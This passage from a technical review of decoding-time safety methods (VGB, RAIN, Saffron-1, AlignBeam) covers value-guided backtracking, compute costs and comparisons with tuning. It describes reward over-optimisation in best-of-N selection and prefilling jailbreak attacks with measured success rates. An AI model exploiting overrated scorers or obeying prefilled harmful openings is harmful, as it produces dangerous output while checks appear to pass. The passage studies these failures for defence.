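The bias is hard to see at 100 letters, because the number of a's in a correct answer typically varies by about five either way. At 10,000 letters, it typically varies by only 50, and the output distribution is almost entirely wrong. An answer with equal numbers of a and b is then about 85,000 times rarer than it should be.

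Yet no single estimate is off by more than 10%, however long the text. The errors accumulate because the estimates are used one step at a time, so each choice between a and b introduces the 10% error again, and nothing later cancels it. Every answer in this example is still acceptable, but the answers appear in the wrong proportions. A scorer that slightly overrated cautious phrases might similarly distort real text, with an effect too small to notice in a paragraph but obvious in a long document.

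Errors don't build up like this if the estimates are consistent, meaning that the value of each text equals the average value of its possible next steps. Such estimates are the exact values for some target, though not quite the intended one. The running log-ratio score from a DPO-tuned model has this property automatically. Rohatgi and colleagues suggest that this is why such scores seem to guide individual steps better than separately trained value networks. That explanation would fit Qiu and colleagues' tree search results, described earlier.

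### A score that arrives late

In another example, the model writes 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the target favours ones, so each digit should be 1 about 73% of the time. The scorer is one digit behind and gives each text the true value of the same text without its last digit. Both options for the next digit therefore get the same score, and the system picks each half the time, as it would without guidance.

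The information arrives one digit too late, so a system can use it only if it can delete the previous digit. Scorers for real text can lag in a similar way, as some of the guard and reward models described earlier did, which may partly explain why longer buffers worked so well in CARE.

### A random walk that can go back

The remedy that Rohatgi and colleagues propose is an algorithm called VGB, for value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking. It wanders up and down the tree of partial answers. From its current text, it can add a step or delete the last one, and it chooses at random with these weights:

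- for each possible next step, the model's probability for that step times the estimated value of the longer text;
- for going back one step, the estimated value of the current text.

The version in the proofs also stays where it is half the time, which is a technical convenience.

The weights in the late-score example make the walk go back 41% of the time after a 1 and 65% of the time after a 0. The walk therefore tends to keep good digits and delete bad ones, even though the scores did not help it choose them in the first place.

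Finished answers come out in the right proportions because of how the walk weights the links in the tree. Each link joins a text to the same text with one more step, and its weight is the model's probability for the longer text times that text's estimated value. The walk uses the same weight in both directions, so in the long run the time it spends at any text is proportional to the total weight of that text's links. A finished answer has only one link, and if its final score is exact, that link weighs $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp(r/\beta)$, which is the answer's weight in the target. Errors in the estimated values of unfinished texts therefore affect how long the walk takes to reach the right proportions, but don't change those proportions.

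Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum devised a walk of this kind in 1989 to draw random solutions to combinatorial problems using only rough counts of how many solutions each partial choice allowed. VGB generalises their walk by replacing the counts with value estimates and the uniform starting distribution with a language model.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem makes two assumptions, where $\widehat W$ is the estimated value and $\varepsilon$ the largest relative error:

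$$\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon}\le\frac{\widehat W(x,y_{1:t})}{W(x,y_{1:t})}\le 1+\varepsilon\ \text{ for } t<H,\qquad \widehat W(x,y_{1:H})=\exp\!\big(r(x,y_{1:H})/\beta\big)$$

The estimate must be within a fixed factor of the truth for every partial answer, and the score of every finished answer must be exact. If so, VGB needs a number of moves of order

$$H^2\,(1+\varepsilon)^4\,\log(1/\delta)$$

leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors. If the walk is then at a finished answer, that answer comes from a distribution within total variation distance $\delta$ of the target.

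The error $\varepsilon$ does not have to shrink as answers get longer. Larger errors require more moves but don't make the result less accurate. The factor $(1+\varepsilon)^4$ is about 1.5 when estimates are up to 10% out, and 16 when they are out by up to a factor of two, as in the late-score example. The walk may also end partway through an answer, and the system then has to run it again. These reruns can raise the total number of moves to order $H^3$, though a variant that stays longer at finished answers brings it back to $H^2$.

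The square comes from the backward moves. With perfect values, the weight for going back equals the combined weight of all the next steps, so the walk retreats half the time. A walk that is equally likely to go either way takes $H^2$ moves on average to get from the prompt to its first finished answer. For an answer of 20 chunks, that is 400 moves, compared with 20 for ordinary decoding. VGB makes these extra moves even when the scorer makes no mistakes, because it cannot detect that the scores are correct.

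The first assumption is demanding because it rules out a scorer that gives zero to a text that could still turn out well, which the walk would then never reach. Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result for estimates that are accurate only on average over the target's answers. This result does not need exact final scores, but its bound on the number of moves grows with $H^5$, and it guarantees only that most good answers don't become too rare. For 20 steps and 10% average error, it guarantees that all but a tenth of the target's answers are at most about 12,000 times rarer than they should be.

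Training does not normally control even that average, because developers usually train a value function on text the model writes by itself. The function is therefore accurate on average for that text. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that such accuracy is not enough in general, because the target may concentrate on text the model seldom writes. For example, a base model that nearly always gives harmful answers to some type of question would supply few examples of the answers the search is meant to find.

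### Experiments with brackets and code

In one test, a small model had to complete strings of brackets so that they nested correctly, where [()] is valid and ([)] is not. Its training data contained mostly square brackets. Rohatgi and colleagues then gave it an opening of 16 round brackets, which it could rarely complete correctly, and trained a value function on 10,000 of its attempts. The table compares methods over 3,000 completions each. "One-way guidance" weights each token by its estimated value and never rewinds.

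| Method | Steps per answer | Valid answers | Different valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 17 | 2.8% | 43 |
| One-way guidance | 17 | 58.0% | 132 |
| Best of 8 candidates at every token | 136 | 97.5% | 18 |
| VGB | 393 | 93.2% | 137 |
| VGB with momentum | 78 | 96.4% | 120 |

Rewinding raised the share of valid answers from 58% to 93% but took 23 times as many steps. A walk with perfect values would have needed 289 steps, the square of 17. One-way guidance often made its first mistake between the fourth and eighth tokens, and the average estimated value dropped soon afterwards, early enough for the drop to be useful.

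VGB looks less impressive when the goal is a single valid answer. Taking the best of eight candidates at every token was more reliable and used about a third as much computation, although it kept producing the same few answers. If the system could check finished strings exactly, it could also repeat one-way guidance until it succeeded, which would take about 29 steps on average. VGB combines variety with accuracy, which matters more for a system meant to preserve the model's range than for one that needs a single harmless reply.

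The momentum version discourages the walk from reversing direction, which removes most of the extra computation. But in a further test on 12 unfamiliar beginnings, it matched the target distribution no better than one-way guidance. The original VGB did better on all 12, reducing the average error in where brackets opened from 0.39 to 0.25. All the methods in that test could check finished strings exactly. Drawing whole answers until one is valid is guaranteed to give the right distribution, but VGB needed fewer steps on 10 of the 12 beginnings. On the hardest, it took 441 steps instead of 981.

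In a more realistic task, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for a Python function that adds an item to a list. VGB came closer than one-way guidance to the right distribution of list lengths, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The two methods did not clearly differ in the types of object in the lists or the number of different answers. VGB's advantage in accuracy on this task disappeared when the value function received the model's internal state for only the latest token instead of an average over the answer so far.

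VGB can help without a trained value function. When the same model had to write a sentence without the letter "e", blocking each token that contained one led to a story about "hamburgars", presumably because the model had already written the first part of the word. VGB used a crude estimate of the chance that the remaining tokens would avoid "e", and GPT-4o-mini rated its sentences more coherent. In a synthetic task designed to delay the score, VGB also took less actual running time once the value function had some training. On most tasks, though, its benefits required extra computation.

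### A simpler way to go back

Botta and colleagues tested a procedure that needs less computation. After each token, a small classifier uses the language model's internal state to estimate whether the text is still correct. If it predicts an error, the system deletes the last few tokens, replaces them with the model's most probable choices, and resumes sampling. It can do this only a fixed number of times per answer. The researchers chose the most probable tokens because unfamiliar text seemed to cause many of the model's mistakes.

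They first tried it on bracket strings cut off just before a known error, where rewinding could help most. Ordinary sampling from these strings succeeded 33% of the time. Allowing up to four deletions of six tokens each raised this to 92%, but four deletions of two tokens raised it to only 52%, so the distance mattered a great deal, as it did in CARE. On 10,000 new beginnings, four deletions of four tokens reduced errors from 240 to 179, about a quarter.

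For Python test cases written by CodeLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model, the procedure produced different, correct tests for 71.4% of requests, compared with 66.0% for the best ordinary sampling. Replacing the classifier with random numbers gave 66.3%. The uncertainties are large enough that the gain might be smaller than it looks, but the comparison suggests that rewinding helps little unless the scores are informative. Each false alarm wastes one of only four available deletions, and the system did better when it rewound only if the classifier was very confident of an error (71.4% against 67.6%).

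### Why RAIN inherits no guarantee

RAIN also moves around a tree of partial answers, but it follows the highest selection score instead of moving at random with the probabilities that VGB's proof requires. It also can't delete a chunk once it has committed it, while VGB can return all the way to the prompt. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to RAIN, or to CARE, which goes back a fixed distance whenever a guard flags the output.

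RAIN's scores would fit the theorem poorly anyway. With $\beta=1$, a "harmful" verdict corresponds to a value of 0.37 and a "harmless" one to 2.72. A wrong verdict is therefore off by a factor of 7.4, and the fourth power of that is about 3,000. VGB's guarantee would still hold if the final scores were exact, but it would allow too many moves to be useful in practice. RAIN's averaging over several continuations may reduce such errors, by an amount that depends on the model and the question.

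The other assumption, that finished answers are scored exactly, is the more serious obstacle. RAIN has only another score from the same model. Suppose that in the barking dog example the scorer gives the poison answer +1 instead of −1. The target probability of the poison answer rises from 18% to 62%. VGB would reproduce that 62%, and extra moves would only bring its output closer to it. More generally, Rohatgi and colleagues show that if the final values are within a factor $k$ of the truth, each answer's probability can be wrong by a factor of up to $k^2$, even after unlimited searching.

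### When more searching makes things worse

Best-of-N keeps the highest-rated of $N$ complete drafts, so a small flaw in the final score can determine which draft is chosen. Suppose 20% of a model's drafts are good, nearly all the rest are poor, and the scorer ranks these correctly. But one draft in 1,000 is harmful, and the scorer rates it above everything else.

| Drafts | Good answer chosen | Poor answer chosen | Harmful answer chosen |
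|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 80% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 88% | 11% | 1% |
| 30 | 97% | 0.1% | 3% |
| 100 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0% | 63% |

The scorer rates 99.9% of drafts correctly, but when the system chooses from 1,000 drafts, it usually picks a harmful one. This happens because choosing the highest score favours drafts that the scorer overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

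Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound with the same shape. Compared with a better way of answering, the quality that best-of-N gives up is at most of order

$$\frac{R\,C\,\log(R/\sigma)}{N}+\sigma\sqrt{N}$$

Here $R$ is the highest possible reward and $\sigma^2$ is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's own drafts. $C$ measures how much more often the better policy gives its answers than the model does, so it is large when the model rarely gives them. The left-hand term falls as $N$ grows, because more drafts make a good one more likely. The right-hand term rises, because more drafts give the scorer more chances to make a serious mistake. Huang and colleagues construct cases where the loss does grow with $\sqrt{N}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the rise is not just an artifact of the proof.

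They found the same pattern on grade-school mathematics. With 8,192 drafts from Phi-3-Mini and a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy ended up 5.6% below the model's ordinary accuracy. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the same number of drafts raised it by 13.1%. A system can thus use thousands of times more computation and give worse answers, and without an independent check its operator would see only that the scores kept rising.

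Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much a high score can raise an answer's probability. Its target is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{\hat r(x,y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\hat r$ is the scorer's rating and $\lambda$ is a cut-off chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. An answer's weight grows in proportion to how far its rating exceeds the cut-off, instead of exponentially. In the example above, suppose the ratings are 1 for the overrated harmful draft, 0.9 for good drafts and 0 for poor ones. With $\beta=0.1$, the cut-off is 0.40, and the harmful draft makes up 0.6% of the target. Drawing more drafts only brings the output closer to that figure.

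With the weak reward model, this method finished 0.9% above the ordinary answers, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change, instead of 5.6% below them. With the strongest reward model, it gained slightly less than best-of-N. It limits the damage that additional search can do, but it does not correct the scores, and the best $\beta$ depends on how inaccurate the scores are, which the operator may not know.

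RAIN has some protection against scoring errors because it stops once an option scores well enough, instead of searching for the highest score. An easy question therefore gives the scorer few chances to make a mistake. A hard question takes a longer search, and most of the options that pass may be mistakes. In the earlier example based on LLaMA 30B's accuracy, 30% of the candidates and 9% of those that passed were harmful. If an attack raised the first figure to 90%, the second would rise to 68%. Scoring several continuations before committing a chunk would lower that second figure, but only if the scorer's mistakes vary from one continuation to the next.

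## What self-evaluation and rewinding cost in compute

Tuning takes a lot of computation once, while self-evaluation and rewinding add computation to every answer, because the system scores its own drafts and discards some of the text it writes. Li and colleagues found that RAIN took roughly four times as long as ordinary decoding. Whether that is too much depends on whether time or total computation matters more, how long the answers are, and how many the system will have to write.

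### Adding up the parts

Suppose the search commits chunks of $m$ tokens, samples $q$ candidate chunks whenever it expands the tree, and makes $k$ passes before each commitment. It samples $q$ candidates at the start and $q$ more on every pass, so it writes $(k+1)qm$ tokens to keep $m$. On every pass, the model also reads a scoring prompt. If it processes $e$ tokens to score one text, counting both orders of the options, the number of tokens processed for each token kept is

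$$r_{\text{tokens}}=(k+1)\,q+\frac{k\,e}{m}$$

Apart from reading the question, ordinary decoding processes one token for each token kept, so this figure is also the ratio between the two methods. A system that kept the useful branches from one search for the next could skip the initial candidates and replace $k+1$ with $k$.

Li and colleagues give values for the exploration constant and the similarity discount but not for $q$, the chunk length or the limits on passes, so the numbers in this example are invented. The question has 20 tokens and the answer has 100, with $m=10$, $q=4$ and $k=3$. The scoring prompt has 125 tokens: 30 for instructions, 20 for the question, an average of 50 for the answer and 25 for the options. Reading it in both orders takes 250 tokens.

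| Tokens processed per token kept | Scoring prompt read from scratch | Scoring prompt cached |
|---|---|---|
| Writing candidates | 16 | 16 |
| Scoring | 75 | 18 |
| Total | 91 | 34 |

The second column is lower because of the KV cache. RAIN's prompt puts the options last, so the text before them is the same for both orders of the options. A system that stores this shared text has to process only the newest chunk and two versions of the options, which makes $e=10+2\times25=60$. It needs a separate cache from the one used to write the answer, because the stored results for a word depend on all the text before it and the scoring prompt opens with different instructions.

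These caches take up little memory. LLaMA 30B caches about 1.6 megabytes per token at 16-bit precision, so the 160 candidate tokens of one search in this example would add about a quarter of a gigabyte to the model's 65 gigabytes of weights. Li and colleagues' statement that RAIN needs about as much memory as ordinary decoding is therefore reasonable, at least for one conversation at a time.

### Tokens, operations, time and waiting

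A model with $N$ parameters needs about $2N$ floating-point operations to process a token, whether the token is in the input or generated. By this rule of thumb, the cached search in the example does 34 times as much arithmetic as ordinary decoding.

The search need not take 34 times as long as ordinary decoding. A model writes one token per run, but it can read a whole prompt in a single run and extend several candidates at once. When only a few texts are in progress, the model spends most of each run fetching its weights from memory, so extra tokens add little time. In the example, ordinary decoding takes ten runs per chunk. The search takes 43, with four rounds of ten runs to write candidates and three runs for scoring. If all runs take equally long, the search takes 4.3 times as long as ordinary decoding.

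That is close to RAIN's measured ratio, but very different settings would fit just as well. For example, a search that wrote two candidates one after the other, made a single pass and scored the two orders separately would take 42 runs per chunk but process far fewer tokens. The measured time is therefore a poor guide to how much arithmetic RAIN does.

On a busy server, the operator can fill the spare capacity in each run with other people's requests. The extra candidates then take up capacity those requests could use, so the real overhead moves from the time ratio towards the token ratio. Li and colleagues provide code that divides a set of questions among several processes, for example four processes with two graphics processors each. This finishes the whole set sooner without speeding up any single answer.

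The user's wait also depends on how much of the work can run in parallel. At 50 milliseconds per run, ordinary decoding shows its first word almost immediately and completes a 100-token answer in 5 seconds. The search would show its first ten tokens after about 2 seconds and finish after 21.5. Best-of-N shows nothing until it has written and scored complete drafts, but it can write them in parallel and might finish in little more than 5 seconds. CARE's waiting tokens, described earlier, measure part of the user's wait. Searches are harder to speed up with more hardware because each pass depends on the last. The same is true of VGB, whose number of steps grows with the square of the answer's length.

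### RAIN's measured times

On the HH questions, RAIN took 4.36 times as long as ordinary decoding with LLaMA 30B, 3.95 times with LLaMA 65B and 3.78 times with LLaMA-2 70B. Li and colleagues observe that the overhead is smaller for larger, safer models. The stopping rule would explain this, because such models should finish most searches early. LLaMA-2 70B, which had the lowest ratio, was also by far the best at judging harm. Even a model that never wrote anything harmful would be slower with RAIN, because each search requires a minimum number of passes.

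These averages would probably rise under attack. LLaMA 30B gave harmless answers to 82% of the HH questions without any search, so many of its searches should have been short. An attack that made most candidates harmful would make more searches run to their maximum length. Someone could deliberately send such requests to raise a service's computing bill, though the limit on passes caps the increase.

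Answer length also affects the time ratio. In the Willis Tower example, ordinary decoding produced 65 words and RAIN produced a 12-word refusal. If the ratio compares whole answers, short refusals make RAIN look faster than it is per word. Long refusals, or explanations that replace a short harmful answer, would make it look slower.

### RAIN compared with 500 drafts

Li and colleagues also compared RAIN with the best-of-500 selection described earlier. The table shows the share of final answers that GPT-4 judged harmless.

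| Method | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary answer | 82.2% | 81.2% | 64.4% |
| Best of 500 | 88.1% | 81.7% | 64.4% |
| RAIN | 97.0% | 86.6% | 69.3% |

All nine percentages are consistent with a test of 202 questions. If the test had that many, RAIN gave 196 harmless answers with LLaMA 30B and best-of-500 gave 178, a difference too large to be explained by chance. With each of the 7B models, RAIN led by only ten answers, which could easily be chance. Chance is also a more plausible explanation than a real improvement, because the smaller models' judgements were barely better than guesses.

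By the counting rule above, writing and scoring a complete 100-token draft means processing about three tokens per answer token. Best-of-500 would so process about 1,500 tokens for each token in the final answer, compared with 34 for the invented search. RAIN got better results than best-of-500 and almost certainly used much less computation.

However, most of the 500 drafts may have been unnecessary. A self-evaluation score can only be −1, 0 or +1, so if the model ranked drafts by these scores, many would have tied for first place. If each draft has a 60% chance of scoring +1, there is a 97% chance that at least one of four drafts does, and further drafts only add ties. Best-of-4 might have come close to the 88.1% that best-of-500 reached, with less compute than RAIN.

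The experiment is therefore good evidence that RAIN uses LLaMA 30B's judgements more effectively than ranking finished drafts does. One likely reason is that RAIN scores many partial answers, so a harmful answer has to pass several checks. The experiment is much weaker evidence about efficiency, because it does not include best-of-N with a similar amount of compute to RAIN.

### When tree search lost to best-of-N

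Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) made the comparison at equal computation in *SAFFRON-1* and found that tree search did worse. (This is a different Qiu from the TreeBoN author.) They used Llama 3 8B, a tuned model, to write the answers and Llama Guard 3 1B, a small guard model, to score them. They attacked the model by prefilling, or forcing its answer to begin with ten tokens from a harmful answer, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content". The model then wrote at most 32 more tokens, and the guard scored only those.

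They tested Monte Carlo tree search and beam search alongside best-of-N. Beam search keeps a few of the best partial answers at each step and extends only those. At about 90 TFLOP per answer (one TFLOP is a trillion floating-point operations), the attack succeeded about 50% of the time against best-of-N, 70% against beam search and 80% against Monte Carlo tree search.

This test used only a tenth of the HEx-PHI dataset, and the reported rates are consistent with a sample of 32 prompts, so each figure could easily be off by about nine percentage points. But the methods ranked in the same order when Qiu and colleagues compared them at equal computation on HEx-PHI and on a second dataset of 200 prompts, Ai2 Refusals.

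| Method | Attack success, Ai2 Refusals | Attack success, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-N | 28.5% | 58.2% |
| Saffron-1 | 17.5% | 40.9% |

Qiu and colleagues attribute the extra compute to repeated calls to the scorer. Best-of-N calls it once per draft, whereas a tree search calls it for every candidate at every step. Even a guard with an eighth as many parameters as the writing model can use a lot of compute if it rereads everything from the beginning on each call. A 250-token guard prompt would take about 0.5 TFLOP, as much as the 8B model uses to write 32 tokens. With 90 TFLOP, best-of-N could write and score about 90 complete drafts of that length. A search that compared four candidates for each of 32 tokens would use 64 TFLOP on scoring alone while following a single path.

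In their tests, increasing the number of candidates in beam search from two to four reduced attack success from 78.1% to 56.2% but raised computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. For Monte Carlo tree search, looking two steps ahead reduced attack success from 90.6% to 87.5%, a difference of one prompt out of 32, and raised computation from 81 to 87 TFLOP.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that more exploration makes search less efficient, but this depends on the compute limit they chose. They measure efficiency by dividing that limit by the computation used, taking the logarithm, and dividing the result by the attack success rate. With their limit of 500 TFLOP for beam search, efficiency falls from 1.80 to 0.80 when the number of candidates doubles. With a limit of 10,000 TFLOP, it would rise from 5.6 to 6.1. The original figures are more informative. Doubling the candidates took 2.6 times as much computation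 and lowered attack success by 22 percentage points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the harm at stake.

### Scoring every next token at once

Saffron-1 removes most of the scorer calls. An ordinary scorer returns one number per text, so comparing 20 possible next tokens takes 20 calls. Qiu and colleagues trained a scorer that takes the text so far and returns a predicted safety score for every token in the vocabulary, so each partial answer needs only one call no matter how many tokens the search considers. The search keeps a fixed number of partial answers, extends each with tokens to which the writing model assigns high probability, and keeps the best-scoring results. It doesn't rewind, because it keeps several alternatives at once.

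To train this scorer, they had Llama Guard 3 1B rate the HH texts token by token, which produced 4 million scores. They then fine-tuned the same guard to predict each score one token earlier. Each training text gives a score only for the token that came next, so the scorer must learn about other tokens from other texts. The search excludes tokens that never appear in the training data, because their predicted scores would be arbitrary. For the rest, most predictions were within 1 point of the original guard's score, on a scale from about −10 to +10.

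The system also shares its cache between partial answers. If a search holds eight 32-token texts with the same first 24 tokens, separate caches would store $8\times32=256$ tokens. A shared cache stores the first 24 tokens once and the last 8 tokens of each text separately, for a total of $24+8\times8=88$ tokens.

With these changes, Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce attack success to around 40%, while the strongest alternative needed about 190. It also did better than a version of best-of-N with the same shared caching, so caching alone doesn't explain its lead. Keeping more partial answers reduced attack success on HEx-PHI from 82.7% with one to 49.7% with 16 and 33.6% with 64, the largest number tried.

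The trained scorer departs from RAIN's premise that nothing needs training, but training it takes little compute. Labelling 4 million tokens and training on them once would take about 32,000 TFLOP by the usual rules of thumb. If the scorer saves 130 TFLOP per answer, it would make up for that after about 250 answers. However, it only works with writing models that divide text into the same tokens, so a new model family may need a new scorer.

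### How far the two results fit together

Differences between the scorers probably explain much of the disagreement. RAIN's best-of-500 relied on a model's judgments of its own text, which were only moderately accurate and probably produced many ties. The Saffron-1 tests used Llama Guard, which gave graded scores, so additional drafts had a better chance of producing a clear winner and best-of-N was a stronger baseline.

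The attack also prefilled the opening of the answer, which rewinding cannot change. RAIN depends on being able to replace a harmful opening before the rest of the answer follows from it. The answers were also short, which limited the savings from abandoning a bad draft early. If the limit is 32 tokens, abandoning a draft after ten saves at most 22, but it could save hundreds in a longer answer.

Li and colleagues measured time, which understates the compute used to generate candidates in parallel and process prompts. Qiu and colleagues counted operations, which include this compute in full. The compute budgets also differed greatly. Generating a 32-token answer with an 8B model takes about 0.5 TFLOP, so Qiu and colleagues' budget of 90 TFLOP is roughly 176 times that, although part of it went to processing prompts and scoring. RAIN's operation count is unknown, but it would be much lower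 with moderate settings like those in the invented example.

Compute does not explain everything, though. RAIN beat best-of-500 by nine points with LLaMA 30B, and best-of-500 surely used more compute. In the Saffron-1 tests, attacks still succeeded about 90% of the time after Monte Carlo tree search had used 81 TFLOP, hardly different from no defence. Qiu and colleagues offer a second reason, that safety questions have no fixed answer. A search therefore can't check its answers by majority vote as it can in mathematics, but this is also true of RAIN's questions.

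The tree searches they tested also differed from RAIN, so their results don't show how RAIN would do under prefilling. A convincing test would give RAIN and best-of-N the same graded scorer, the same long answers and the same budget, and report both operations and time. The TreeBoN results described earlier come closest to matching the budgets, and in those results tree search clearly beat best-of-N only with a scorer designed for partial text. Tree search seems likely to be worth the compute it uses only if its scores for unfinished answers are informative and need little computation.

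### Slowdowns of more recent methods

A comparison by Chawla, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) suggests that methods that intervene during decoding typically slow generation by a factor of about four. Their own system, AlignBeam, mixes the next-token probabilities of a small, safety-tuned model into the main model's for the first few tokens of an answer. It produces several openings this way, the main model finishes each one, and a small judge selects the safest result.

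| Method | Time relative to ordinary decoding |
|---|---|
| AlignBeam with one continuation | about 2 |
| Fixed refusal phrase at the start of the answer | 2.4–3.2 |
| RAIN | 3.78–4.36 |
| Llama Guard checking answers | 3.9–5.5 |
| Llama Guard checking prompts | 4.1–6.0 |
| AlignBeam with three continuations | 4.6–6.6 |
| Contrastive decoding | 4.8–5.4 |
| Proxy tuning | 4.9–5.4 |

Proxy tuning shifts a model's logits by the difference between the logits of a small tuned model and those of its untuned version. The figures in the RAIN row come from Li and colleagues, who tested models with 30 to 70 billion parameters on the HH questions. Chawla and colleagues measured the other methods on 8-billion-parameter models with openly harmful requests, where RAIN's searches might well take longer, so the table doesn't show that RAIN is faster than AlignBeam.

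Some of the other rows measure more than the method itself. A guard that checks only the user's prompt should add very little time, but the common test setup generated three continuations, which probably accounts for most of the slowdown. Starting an answer with a fixed refusal phrase also requires hardly any extra computation, so its ratio of 2.4–3.2 may reflect longer answers. The upper end of AlignBeam's range is also doubtful. Chawla and colleagues give a ratio of 6.61 for a mathematics model, but the times they list, 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, imply 4.6. Correcting this would lower the top of the range only to 6.51, the ratio for a finance model.

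With AlignBeam, a general 8B model took an average of 16.9 seconds to answer instead of 3.3. Finishing the continuations took about 69% of AlignBeam's time and the mixed opening tokens took 30%, so the number of continuations largely determines the running time. With only one continuation, the judge has nothing to choose between, but the system still kept about 80% of the safety gain and took about twice the ordinary time. As with RAIN, much of the benefit may come from a fairly small part of the extra computation.

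### When tuning becomes cheaper

A developer who expects to serve many answers can compare a one-time training cost with a cost that recurs. Training a model with $N$ parameters takes about $6N$ operations per token, because the model has to compute both its predictions and the corrections to its weights. Generating a token takes about $2N$. If a decoding method multiplies the cost of generation by $r$, tuning on $T$ tokens and then serving $S$ tokens costs the same as decoding-time alignment when

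$$6NT+2NS=2NrS\quad\Longrightarrow\quad S=\frac{3T}{r-1}$$

The number of parameters cancels out. If $T$ is 100 million tokens, RAIN's ratio of 4.36 for LLaMA 30B puts the break-even point at about 89 million served tokens, or 446,000 answers of 200 tokens. A service that generates 10,000 such answers a day would reach this point in about six weeks, while a research group that needs only a few thousand answers would never reach it.

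| Cost ratio $r$ | Break-even after tuning on 100 million tokens |
|---|---|
| 1.1 (occasional rollback) | 3 billion served tokens |
| 2 | 300 million |
| 4.36 (RAIN's measured time) | 89 million |
| 34 (tokens processed in the invented example) | 9 million |

These figures are illustrative, not estimates of real costs. The third row uses time as a stand-in for computation, and the last row shows how much that matters. The formula also leaves out data, staff, failed training runs and the extra memory that training needs. RLHF would take more computation than $6N$ per token because the model also has to generate answers for the reward model to score. These omissions understate what tuning requires. But 100 million tokens is a lot for supervised fine-tuning, and a run on 1 million would break even after 0.9 million served tokens.

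The comparison also depends on how often the goal changes. A developer who revised the safety policy every two weeks and retuned the model each time might never reach the break-even point before the next revision. Like tuning, optimising a prompt uses compute once, up front, but it is usually much easier to repeat.

Li and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by generating answers with RAIN and fine-tuning the model on them, though they did not test this. The generation adds $2NrT$ operations to the cost of training, which moves the break-even point to

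$$S=\frac{(r+3)\,T}{r-1}$$

At $r=4.36$, this is about 2.2 times the number of training tokens. A developer who fine-tuned on 1 million tokens of RAIN's output would recover the compute used after about 11,000 answers of 200 tokens each. The fine-tuned model would generate text at ordinary speed but would not check each answer, and it could learn from any harmful answers that RAIN had accepted.

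## How the results compare with tuning-based alignment

The break-even calculation assumes that a decoding method and a tuning run give equally good answers. Several experiments show that decoding methods can improve a base model, but few compare the improved base model with a tuned one.

### RAIN on the base models of 2023

Li and colleagues ran their main test in 2023 on LLaMA (7–65 billion parameters), LLaMA-2 (7–70 billion) and the older GPT-neo (1.3 and 2.7 billion), all now several generations old. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers to the HH questions for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

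With LLaMA 30B, harmlessness rose from 82% to 97% and helpfulness held steady. GPT-neo did not improve. The small LLaMA models became slightly less helpful, but the loss was smaller in larger models. The table lists GPT-4's results for four models alongside the accuracy of each model's self-evaluations.

| Model | Accuracy of verdicts | Harmful answers, ordinary decoding | Harmful answers, RAIN | Share removed |
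|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 52% | 35.6% | 30.7% | 14% |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 52% | 18.8% | 13.4% | 29% |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 61% | 8.9% | 1.7% | 81% |
| LLaMA 30B | 81% | 17.8% | 3.0% | 83% |

Li and colleagues call RAIN's benefit an emergent capability of larger models. Most of the table fits a simpler explanation, that the search helps a model only as far as the model can recognise harm. LLaMA-2 13B fits less well, because RAIN removed four fifths of its harmful answers even though its verdicts were right only 61% of the time. The search visits chunks more often if the model assigns them high probability, so RAIN may also have helped by making answers more typical, since this model's typical answer was already harmless. Replacing the verdicts with random scores, as Botta and colleagues did for their classifier, would separate the two effects.

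Harm may also be unusually hard for a small model to judge. When LLaMA 7B continued film reviews and judged whether they were positive, RAIN raised the share of positive reviews from 62% to 82%, but it raised the same model's harmlessness by only five points.

Ten people, none of them authors of the paper, also rated LLaMA-2 13B's answers to the HH questions. Li and colleagues shuffled the answers so that their order would not influence the ratings. The raters judged 96.6% of answers harmless with RAIN and 89.5% without it. GPT-4's figures were 98.3% and 91.1%, about 1.6 points higher in both conditions, so the gain from RAIN was almost identical under either judge (7.1 and 7.2 points). This is good evidence that the gain does not depend on using GPT-4 as the judge, though it covers only one model and only harmlessness. The finding that larger models stay helpful is based on GPT-4's ratings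 alone. It also provides little evidence about everyday requests, because the questions were sensitive ones, where a polite refusal may count as a reasonable answer.

### One comparison with RLHF and RLAIF

Li and colleagues also trained two models for comparison, both starting from LLaMA 30B. The RLAIF run needed only a set of prompts, without annotations, and the model revised its own answers twice. Both runs used learning rates of 0.0003 for supervised fine-tuning, 0.0005 for the reward model and 0.000014 for reinforcement learning.

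On the HH questions, supervised fine-tuning made LLaMA 30B more harmless, and reinforcement learning made it more harmless still. Li and colleagues call RAIN's result "comparable, if not superior" to both. "Comparable" is fair, but the experiment can't establish which method is better in general.

One reason is that scores on the test were already close to the maximum. RAIN's 97% probably means six harmful answers out of 202. A rival with 14, or 93%, would differ from RAIN by little more than chance could produce. Another reason is that the result of RLHF depends heavily on how well the people running it choose the data, the learning rates and when to stop, and a mediocre choice makes the competing method look better. Li and colleagues had designed RAIN and had no particular reason to spend months perfecting RLHF. There is no sign that they handicapped it, but a single run by a competitor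 is weak evidence about what RLHF can do.

The comparison also covers only harmlessness, on one dataset. It doesn't measure how well a model follows instructions, keeps to a format or holds a conversation, which developers also use tuning to teach. The result was still useful in 2023 for someone who had a large base model but no preference data, and who was worried only about harmful answers. RAIN made the model roughly as harmless as tuning did, without a training run, though each answer took about four times as long as usual.

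### Steering a fifth of the tokens

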